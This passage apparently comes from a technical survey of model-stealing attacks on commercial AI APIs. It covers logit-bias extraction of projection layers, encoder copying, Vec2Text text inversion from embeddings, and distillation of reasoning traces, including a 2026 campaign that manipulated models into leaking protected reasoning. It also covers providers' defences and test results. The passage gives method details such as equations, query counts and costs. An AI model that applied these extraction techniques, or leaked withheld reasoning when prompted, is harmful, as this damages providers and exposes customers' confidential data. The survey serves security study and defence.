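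Take a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two:

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1: hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2: hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3: hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| perhaps | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| always | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| never | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 5 |

The attacker sees the three columns of logits but neither $W$ nor the hidden vectors. The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). So the attacker can find the hidden dimension by sending prompts until new columns are only mixtures of earlier ones, then counting the independent columns.

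In general, let $Q$ be the matrix whose columns are the logits from $n$ prompts and $H$ the matrix of their hidden vectors. Then $Q = WH$, and since $W$ has only $h$ columns,

$$\text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where the rank is the number of independent columns. The two sides are equal if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, which is almost always true once $n$ exceeds $h$.

The argument also works with log probabilities. For any one prompt, every token's log probability differs from its logit by the same constant, and subtracting one token's log probability from all the others removes that constant.

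Real logits contain small rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of $Q$, which measure how widely the columns spread in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. The position of the drop gave the hidden dimension to within one for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757, because it uses only 757 of them at its normal numerical precision.

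The same calculation recovers the projection matrix $W$, but only as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. As with the ReLU networks described earlier, different weights can produce identical outputs. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can recover $W$ exactly from the logits of a transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use.

### What the attacks recovered from commercial models

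Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial language model that returned all its logits. But several returned log probabilities for the top five tokens and also let customers set a logit bias, which OpenAI allows anywhere from −100 to 100. A large bias lifts an otherwise invisible token into the top five. Let $B$ be the bias on token $i$, let $R$ be a reference token with no bias, and let $y_i$ and $y_R$ be the log probabilities that come back. Then

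$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The reference token takes one of the five places, so each query reveals four new logits. Recovering one prompt's logits over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden dimension $h$ takes fewer queries because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models. It confirmed that the hidden dimension they found for each model was correct, but asked them not to publish two of the five.

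| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the projection matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the matrix only for the first two models. For the other three they estimated the cost without running the attack, to keep the weights secure.

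Finlayson and colleagues published measurements of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, using nearly 6,000 outputs, and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They nevertheless suggested a true hidden dimension of 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would have inflated the measurement. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, so 4,096 is a guess. Their inference that the model had around seven billion active parameters depends on that guess and on the assumption that its proportions were similar to those of other models.

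They estimated that learning such things about gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under \$1,000. Collecting enough full outputs to reconstruct all the others could cost more. They found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same query. For an API that picks at random among four versions, they estimated a cost of \$2,724.

Showing fewer log probabilities does not stop the attack if customers can still bias tokens. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1. Applying that bias to another token makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals the other token's probability. If the other token had a probability of 0.1, the top token's log probability would rise by about 0.065. This method recovers each logit to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for the main attack.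 The researchers could also recover logits without any log probabilities, by adjusting biases and observing which token ranked first. The best version of this second method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the main attack.

### One layer is not the whole model

Stealing the projection matrix does not give the attacker a working copy of the language model, because the attacker still lacks the other layers, which turn a prompt into a hidden vector. The matrix would hold about 131 million of the seven billion parameters in LLaMA 7B, or less than 2%, and about 0.4% of the parameters in LLaMA 65B.

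There is also no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers answer "Probably not" when asked whether the attack could extend to the entire model. The rank argument works only if every step is linear, and everything before the last layer passes through non-linear steps. The paper describes no immediate practical consequences and presents the result as important mainly because it is the first precise extraction of any parameters from a deployed language model.

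The attack has some smaller uses. A model's width is a clue to its total size, and the singular values show which of two common methods the model uses to rescale its hidden vector. Knowing the full output space also reduces the number of logits an attacker needs from each new prompt. In the five-token example, an attacker who already has the first two columns needs only two logits from a new prompt to calculate the other three. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this cuts the number of queries needed for a full set of log probabilities from 25,000 to about 800. That would help attackers who reconstruct hidden prompts from log probabilities.

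*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies whether an attacker could imitate the whole model without recovering its layers. Roughly, it assumes that the model's log probabilities, arranged in a matrix with a row for every opening text and a column for every possible continuation, can be closely approximated by a matrix of some low rank $d$. This assumption is stronger than the one in the rank argument above, which limits only the last layer, because it restricts how the model's predictions can depend on all the preceding text.

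The paper proves that if the assumption holds and the learner can request logits for prompts of its choice, an algorithm can produce a close imitation of the model. The time and number of queries it needs grow only polynomially with $d$, the vocabulary size and the text length. The imitation's accuracy depends on how well the low-rank matrix fits.

Learning is much harder without logit queries. The learner then sees only samples of the model's text, and even models of rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem. In that problem, the learner sees strings of random bits, each labeled by whether the bits at a secret set of positions have an odd sum, and some of the labels are wrong. Researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions.

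This result is a long way from a practical attack. A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. If the number grew with the square of the vocabulary size, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require ten billion queries. The hardness result is also about the worst case, and distillation from text alone often works well in practice. But the theory suggests that access to logits may change what an attacker can learn, as well as how fast.

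### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, both restricted customers' use of logit bias and log probabilities together, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

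Customers noticed the change before they knew the reason for it. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one reported that a bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another found that the API now returned the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top five. OpenAI had therefore removed the cheap way to obtain the full set of logits while giving customers more of the top log probabilities.

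Carlini and colleagues list several other defences. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but also some legitimate ways of steering the model. It could add noise to the logits, but this would make the answers less useful. It could also mislead the attacker about the model's hidden dimension by padding the projection matrix with extra columns and feeding them random numbers. A limit on biased queries per prompt would work only if the provider counted them across all its customers.

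By late 2026 the two companies had gone further with some of their leading models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities or let customers set the temperature. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that free control over temperature might also leak logits, so the temperature restriction may block another way of extracting them, although OpenAI gives no reason for either restriction. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 do not mention log probabilities, so customers can't assume that all three models share Astra's restriction.

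The evidence for Google is less formal and comes from a thread on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. J_Kvt reported there that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that this was intended and that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

None of this shows what Anthropic, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek now return. Services that still provide log probabilities usually limit them to 20 candidates per position, as mentioned earlier.

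### What honest customers lose

Scores help a customer decide when to trust an answer. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort insurance claims and wants a person to check any claim where the model's confidence is low. The model returns the same text whether it gave "valid" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the company needs to see the probability. It also needs to check that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Without log probabilities, the company would have to repeat the question and count the answers, which gives only a rough estimate. This hardly works for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about once in a billion samples.

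OpenAI's change in March 2024 also broke a method of evaluating models. Some developers graded models on multiple-choice tests by giving a large bias to the tokens A to E, so that all five appeared among the top log probabilities and could be compared. A single query of this kind looks just like one from the layer-stealing attack, which also raises a few chosen tokens into the top log probabilities. But a test might have a few thousand questions, while the attack on gpt-3.5-turbo needed millions of queries.

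Auditors also lose evidence when an API withholds log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space of a model's possible outputs works as a signature. An auditor could use it to catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own, although slight retraining would defeat the check. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that log probabilities also make it cheap to detect when a provider has changed a model. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and saw no need for APIs to change.

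Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a model's full outputs from an API that returns log probabilities but doesn't offer logit bias. The layer-stealing attack is therefore a good reason to stop biases from affecting the returned log probabilities, but a poor reason to withhold the top log probabilities, which the insurance company needs. Distillation is a better reason to withhold them, because every extra score helps to train a student model. But a student can also learn from text alone, so withholding them would only make distillation less efficient, and honest customers would lose a feature they use.

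## What embeddings reveal

An encoder is a model that turns a customer's input into an embedding, a vector that has the same length whether the input is one word or a whole paragraph. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) studied two commercial endpoints: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers, and Mistral's mistral-embed, which returns 1,024.

Customers rarely look at the individual numbers. They compare whole vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

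$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To search its documents, a company embeds each one, stores the vectors in a database, and later looks for those closest to the vector of a user's question.

A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 16,384 bits. Much of that is redundant, but the embedding still carries far more information than the label. The embeddings of two dog photographs reflect differences in breed, pose and background, even though both photographs get the same label.

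Attackers can use the information in embeddings to copy the encoder, which harms the provider, or to reconstruct the original text from a stored vector, which usually harms a customer.

### Stealing the encoder

Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, copied encoders for images. These encoders had learned without labels, for instance by giving similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. The attacker sends a picture $x$, receives a vector $y$ of $n$ numbers, and passes the same picture through an encoder of their own, $F$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of $F$ to reduce the mean squared error:

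$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(x;\theta)_i - y_i\big)^2$$

This is distillation with vectors instead of text. Another loss function, InfoNCE, also pushes the copy's vector for one picture away from the vectors for other pictures.

An encoder's vectors have no correct answers to check against, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on them and measured its accuracy. The table gives the results of using InfoNCE to copy an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures.

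| Queries | Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR10) | Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR100) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.1% | 88.5% |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 38.9% | 89.0% |
| 200,000 | 79.0% | 53.4% | 90.5% |
| 250,000 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 90.2% |
| Original encoder | 90.3% | 71.5% | 91.9% |

The attacker made about one query for every five pictures used to train the original encoder. The copy looks nearly perfect on clothing but much weaker on 100 classes of object, so a single easy test is weak evidence of how good a stolen encoder is.

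The attacker doesn't need pictures like the ones the encoder learned from. Dziedzic and colleagues also used only photographs of house numbers to copy an encoder trained on CIFAR10. After 50,000 queries, the copy scored 71.8% on CIFAR10's objects, compared with 79.0% for the original. The best loss function depended on the query budget. Mean squared error scored higher than InfoNCE with 1,000 queries (43.4% compared with 38.6%), but it reached only 61.6% with 50,000.

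Researchers compared a copy trained on an encoder's vectors with one trained on labels from a classifier built on the same encoder. On CIFAR10, the copy trained on vectors scored 75.5% and the copy trained on labels scored 66.9%. When the researchers reused both copies to read house numbers, the gap grew to 69.6% against 38.1%. Training on vectors gives a copy features that are useful for tasks other than separating CIFAR10's ten kinds of object, which is what the labels train it to do.

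A similar attack, *StolenEncoder* (2022), produced a copy that scored 79.43% on one task where the target scored 80.67%. These experiments used image encoders that the researchers could run themselves. But *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) cites later work which found that sentence encoders are also easy to copy through an API.

### Reconstructing the text behind a vector

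Many companies keep their vectors with an outside database service and never send it the text. This protects the text only if nobody can work backwards from the vectors. Given a vector $e$ and the encoder $\phi$ that produced it, the attacker wants

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\, \cos\big(\phi(x), e\big)$$

which is the text whose own vector is closest to $e$. Trying every possible text would take far too long. Morris and colleagues built a method called Vec2Text that starts with a guess and improves it:

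1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a model on the pairs to produce a text from a vector.
2. This model makes a first guess at the hidden text.
3. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its vector.
4. A second model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4.

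In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German artist. The first guess got his name right but his birth date and birthplace wrong. The third guess was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

For 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an openly available encoder, the first guess at the text was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 40.6%, and keeping several candidates at each round raised it to 92.0%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the same procedure exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens, though most of the individual words in the longer texts were correct.

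An attacker may not need to recover the text exactly. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on short extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. It reproduced 26% of the extracts exactly and recovered 89% of the full names.

The attack depends on access to the encoder. In a test without the search over several candidates, the version that saw the vectors of its own guesses recovered 52.0% of texts after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for a version that didn't. This access is cheap, as Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million training documents at \$35. Their widest search considered 64 candidates per round, so 50 rounds took at most 3,200 queries, or about one cent for a 32-token text at the same price. A provider would also struggle to recognise the attacker, because search companies also embed millions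 of documents.

Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text to newer encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters:

| Encoder | General instructions | Health-related instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% | 6.0% |
| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% | 7.0% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% | 9.8% |

These exact-recovery rates, which ignore capitalization, don't show that newer encoders leak less than the 92% figure suggests, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections, kept one candidate at a time, and tested on different kinds of text from those used in training. The health-related texts were prompts, many perhaps built on stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so the 47.4% rate is weak evidence about patient records. The study also didn't test the model without the real vector, so it can't show how much of each text the model could have guessed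 from patterns learned in training.

Customers can add random noise to their vectors before storing them. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on search quality (0 to 1) and on how closely the reconstructed wording matched the original (0 to 100):

| Noise level | Search quality | Match with original text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

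Adding noise at a level of 0.01 appears to give strong protection with little loss of usefulness, but the attacker's models had trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy ones might recover more. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defense, in which the customer multiplies every vector by a secret factor. If the factor is a single positive number, this defense seems weak because it changes a vector's length but not its direction.

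### Vectors from an unknown encoder

Vec2Text requires the attacker to query the encoder that produced the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who has stolen an embedding database can still learn something about its contents without that access. Its method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the space of another encoder that the attacker can use freely. The attacker doesn't need to know any text's vector in both spaces, and only has to know roughly what the database holds, such as English text.

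The method relies on a conjecture that encoders with similar training arrange texts in similar patterns, even though the numbers look unrelated. Let $F_1$ translate from the unknown space to the known one and $F_2$ translate back. Training adjusts $F_1$ until another network can't distinguish its translations from real vectors. This alone would allow $F_1$ to turn the vector for a text about football into a realistic vector for a text about cooking. Training therefore also requires that translating a vector there and back approximately recovers it, $F_2(F_1(u)) \approx u$, and that translation preserves the similarities between vectors. In one test, dropping either requirement reduced accuracy to zero.

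Jha and colleagues checked whether each translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. For encoders built on different underlying models, this was true in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. With patient records, which differ greatly from the training text, the range was 1% to 60%. For one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 92% with a million stolen vectors to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

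The translated vectors revealed topics and some details, but usually not exact wording. The researchers applied an inversion method to the translated vectors of 50 company emails, and a language model judged that the output revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, which is a generous measure of success. For example, an email about an expense report ready for approval came out as one about an upcoming expense statement.

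*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other methods. ALGEN, by Chen and colleagues, uses a small number of leaked vectors to align the victim's embedding space with the attacker's. Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues, needs no training in advance because a language model proposes sentences and the attacker checks them against the encoder.

| Attack | Queries to the original encoder | Stolen vectors | Result |
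|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder stealing | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | None | A copy of the encoder |
| Vec2Text | Millions for training, then up to thousands per text | The one to be inverted | Often the exact text, if short |
| ALGEN | Some | A small number | Reconstructed text |
| Zero2Text | Some for each text | The one to be inverted | Reconstructed text |
| vec2vec | None | Tens of thousands | Topics and some details |

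*Embedding Inference Attack* concludes that all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Vec2vec needs neither, so no control on the endpoint can stop it, and only the database owner can prevent it, by protecting the vectors as carefully as the text. Encoder stealing could also make inversion harder to detect, because an attacker with a good copy could test guesses on it instead of the endpoint. Morris and colleagues suggest doing this to save queries.

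### B4B: noise that grows with coverage

Noise can also hinder encoder stealing, but a fixed amount harms honest customers as well as attackers. When Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise that averaged zero, an attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8% and an honest customer's fell from 66.7% to 63.9%.

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, adjust the noise for each account instead. They reason that an honest customer usually has one task, such as sorting clothes, and receives vectors from a small region of the embedding space. Someone copying the whole encoder needs vectors from all over it. B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, in such a way that similar vectors tend to share one. It then tracks the fraction $c$ of buckets that each account has reached and adds noise with standard deviation

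$$\sigma(c) = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the noise that the provider wants at coverage $\beta$, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the noise low until coverage reaches that level. The main tests used $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. An account that has reached 30% of the buckets gets a negligible noise of about 0.0002. At 50% it gets about 0.006, and at 80% it gets 1. Noise of 0.5 was enough to reduce a classifier to guessing. In the tests, honest tasks reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while about 100,000 varied pictures from ImageNet reached 80%.

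An attacker could keep each account's coverage low by spreading queries over several accounts, a form of Sybil attack. B4B therefore gives each account its own random transformation, such as

$$T_U(r) = A_U r + b_U$$

where $r$ is the original vector and $A_U$ and $b_U$ are a matrix and a vector chosen for account $U$. A classifier trained on one account's vectors works almost as well as before, but vectors from two accounts no longer fit together. To combine them, the attacker has to send some of the same pictures through both accounts and learn a mapping from one set of vectors to the other. The researchers gave the attacker 10,000 shared pictures for this.

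| User | Queries | CIFAR10 accuracy, no defence | CIFAR10 accuracy, B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | Whole data set | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, one account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker, one account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, two accounts | 50,000 each | – | 39.6% |
| Attacker, six accounts | 16,700 each | – | 26.6% |

The 12.0% is barely better than guessing among ten classes. A sensible attacker with one account would stop earlier and keep the better copy, so a fairer figure is at least 35.7%. A second account adds only about four points to that.

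The decline with six accounts offers limited reassurance because the total stayed at about 100,000 queries, so with more accounts, each one used a larger share of its queries on the shared pictures. Dubiński and colleagues point out that with ten accounts nothing would be left for training. If an attacker could make 50,000 queries on every account, the shared pictures would take up only a fifth of them, though errors in the mappings would still accumulate. Vec2vec also raises the possibility of aligning accounts without any shared inputs, but it needed tens of thousands of vectors and would have less to match if each account stuck to a narrow subject.

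*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can partly undo defences that rely on noise, which raised the accuracy of stolen copies by as much as 24.63%. It also notes that anomalous queries are hard to define. This is a particular problem for B4B, which was tested on two image encoders and with customers who each had one narrow task. A company that embeds a whole encyclopaedia for a search engine might reach as many buckets as a thief, and would then get noisy vectors. The separate transformations would also force a customer who moved to a new account to embed every stored document again.

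## Generated text and hidden reasoning

A language-model endpoint that returns no log probabilities and no embeddings still returns text, and text is enough to train a student. The attacker trains the student to predict each reply one token at a time. This is called supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of what it should write. For a prompt $x$ and a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

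$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds only about 0.22. A student learns less per token from text than from log probabilities, so attackers rely on large amounts of text. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers aim to collect millions of responses.

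*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) credits Kim and Rush with training a student model on a teacher model's generated text in 2016. In 2023, several groups extended this method to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose the prompt is "A school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 150. How many are left?" A student trained only on the final answer sees "186". It has to learn to jump from the question to the number, and nothing in the example shows how. A student trained on the reasoning also sees that 14 × 24 = 336 and that 336 − 150 = 186. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student can use the same steps on other problems. For a trace $r$ and an answer $y$,

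$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

so the student learns to write the working first and then to read the answer off it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) treats training on answers alone as the special case in which the trace is empty.

Reasoning traces from a leading model may include how it broke up a problem, which tool it tried, and how it noticed and corrected a mistake. A final answer usually leaves out the mistakes, so training a student model on final answers provides few examples of how to recover from one.

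*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH). The figures are the student models' accuracy.

| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
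| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

Traces made a large difference in most rows but hardly any for the smallest Llama model on MATH, perhaps because the student was too weak to follow them. The paper's own defence held students to between 5% and 14%, close to the results for answers alone. Allouah and colleagues found that the traces under this defence had shrunk to a median of two words.

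An attacker loses less than the table indicates when a commercial provider hides its model's reasoning. In this experiment, "answer only" meant a bare result, and a student trained on bare results probably learns to stop working problems out. A commercial model asked the pencil question would normally show the multiplication and subtraction in its visible reply, and a model asked for a program returns the whole program. Hiding the reasoning removes the false starts and checks but leaves much of the method visible.

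Even so, developers regard reasoning as the main target. In its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists attempts to obtain reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can get.

### OpenAI's comparison of exact and visible reasoning

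OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test closer to the commercial case. OpenAI tested how much more skill in cyberattack a student gains from the teacher's exact reasoning than from what customers normally see. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One group of students learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, while the other learned from the exact reasoning traces. The teacher's work consisted of ordinary programming and defensive security tasks, which can also teach skills useful for attacks.

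After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after OpenAI gave the students some further reinforcement learning, those trained on exact reasoning led only when they could use the most compute tested. With less compute, the students trained on visible material did better.

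Other accounts are less precise. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computation per answer. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, says that exact traces produced better students after both stages, without mentioning this condition.

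The condition matters to the case for hiding reasoning. A student trained on long traces may write long traces itself and do badly when it has to stop early, but this explanation is a guess. If it is right, exact reasoning would be most useful to an attacker with enough money to run the student at length. But an advantage at one end of the tested range could also be a quirk of that setting, and only tests with still more compute could show whether it grows. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gaps between students in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues.

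OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this for students trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and more weakly for those trained further. The comparison measures only what exact reasoning adds, not how much the students gained from final responses and summaries, which an attacker would still have if the protection worked perfectly.

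### Summaries and encrypted blocks

OpenAI uses the term "protected reasoning" for the intermediate steps that it withholds. Providers withhold these steps in two ways, often together. The first is to show the customer a summary instead. For the pencil problem, the summary might read "Worked out the total, then subtracted the pencils handed out", which conveys the plan without the exact words.

The second way is to return the reasoning in encrypted form, as a block of data that only the provider can decrypt. The model needs this reasoning later. For example, if a model is fixing a program and asks the customer's software to run a test, it has to continue from its earlier reasoning when the result comes back or work everything out again. The customer's software normally sends the whole conversation again with each new request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot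 AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the software also sends back the encrypted block, so that the provider doesn't have to store it. Anthropic's API works in a similar way, with blocks called "thinking blocks".

Encryption stopped customers from reading a block of reasoning, but in summer 2026 it emerged that they could use the block outside the conversation, account or model that had produced it. The provider's systems would decrypt the block for the model that received it, and the reasoning stayed secret only if that model did not repeat it.

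Attackers and independent researchers both exploited this. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, the operators of a campaign that began in July manipulated the model's interactions rather than breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI published no success rate, so the number of attempts is poor evidence of how much reasoning the operators obtained. Tom's Hardware also describes *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper of 10 August that reports tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. The researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the providers acknowledged their report.

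The weakness also threatened customers' privacy, since reasoning about a confidential contract may repeat parts of it. One of OpenAI's fixes closed a way for someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning to recover its contents.

### Binding reasoning to its origin

The remedy is for the provider to accept a returned block only if it belongs to the same conversation, the same account and a permitted model. The two companies apply these checks somewhat differently.

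| Reasoning bound to | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Anthropic, recent Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Its conversation | If an earlier message has changed, the API drops the reasoning that came after it | If earlier messages, tools or the system prompt have changed, the API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that |
| Its account | The API limits reuse between organisations | On four models, the API drops reasoning from an account that isn't linked to the one sending it |
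| Its model | Older models with weaker safeguards can't read it | Anthropic restricts moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones |

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, says that changing earlier turns is a common technique in illicit distillation. Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can't change earlier turns around a thinking block on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule applies to every API account. The account check also makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

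Binding does little to protect the reasoning a model is producing for the current request, because that reasoning is already in the right conversation. To protect it, the provider has to rely on the model's refusals and on filters. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers to customers who ask. Classifiers check requests for such attempts and check the model's output for leaks, including the data it passes to other software.

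Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage classifier that guards against kinds of misuse other than distillation. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one examines only those that the first has flagged. The first can flag exchanges more readily because its mistakes don't lead directly to a refusal. If it flagged 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, together they would block 0.08% of honest requests. The distillation classifier may well work the same way.

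### How well the defences work

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. The rates below are averages over six attacker models. The last two columns convert them into the average number of attempts per success, assuming every attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts per success, before | Attempts per success, after |
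|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2 | 500 |
| Reasoning for the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4 | About 110 |

Reasoning from an earlier request used to be the easier target and is now the harder one. Binding should have this effect, since it protects only earlier reasoning. However, OpenAI changed the model and the other safeguards at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of binding. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes the test as black-box.

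One attacker model may have done much better than the average. The test also covers only attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers could find, and outsiders sometimes find others, as they did with the summer's weakness. Still, the success rate fell from about one in two to one in 500, so an attacker would need far more attempts per success, even if the true rate for a skilled human team were several times higher.

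*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers a figure Anthropic published on 12 October. The company says that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a fall of about 90% to 99%. If distillers had been taking ten billion tokens a month, a 90% fall would leave them with a billion and a 99% fall with 100 million, a tenfold difference.

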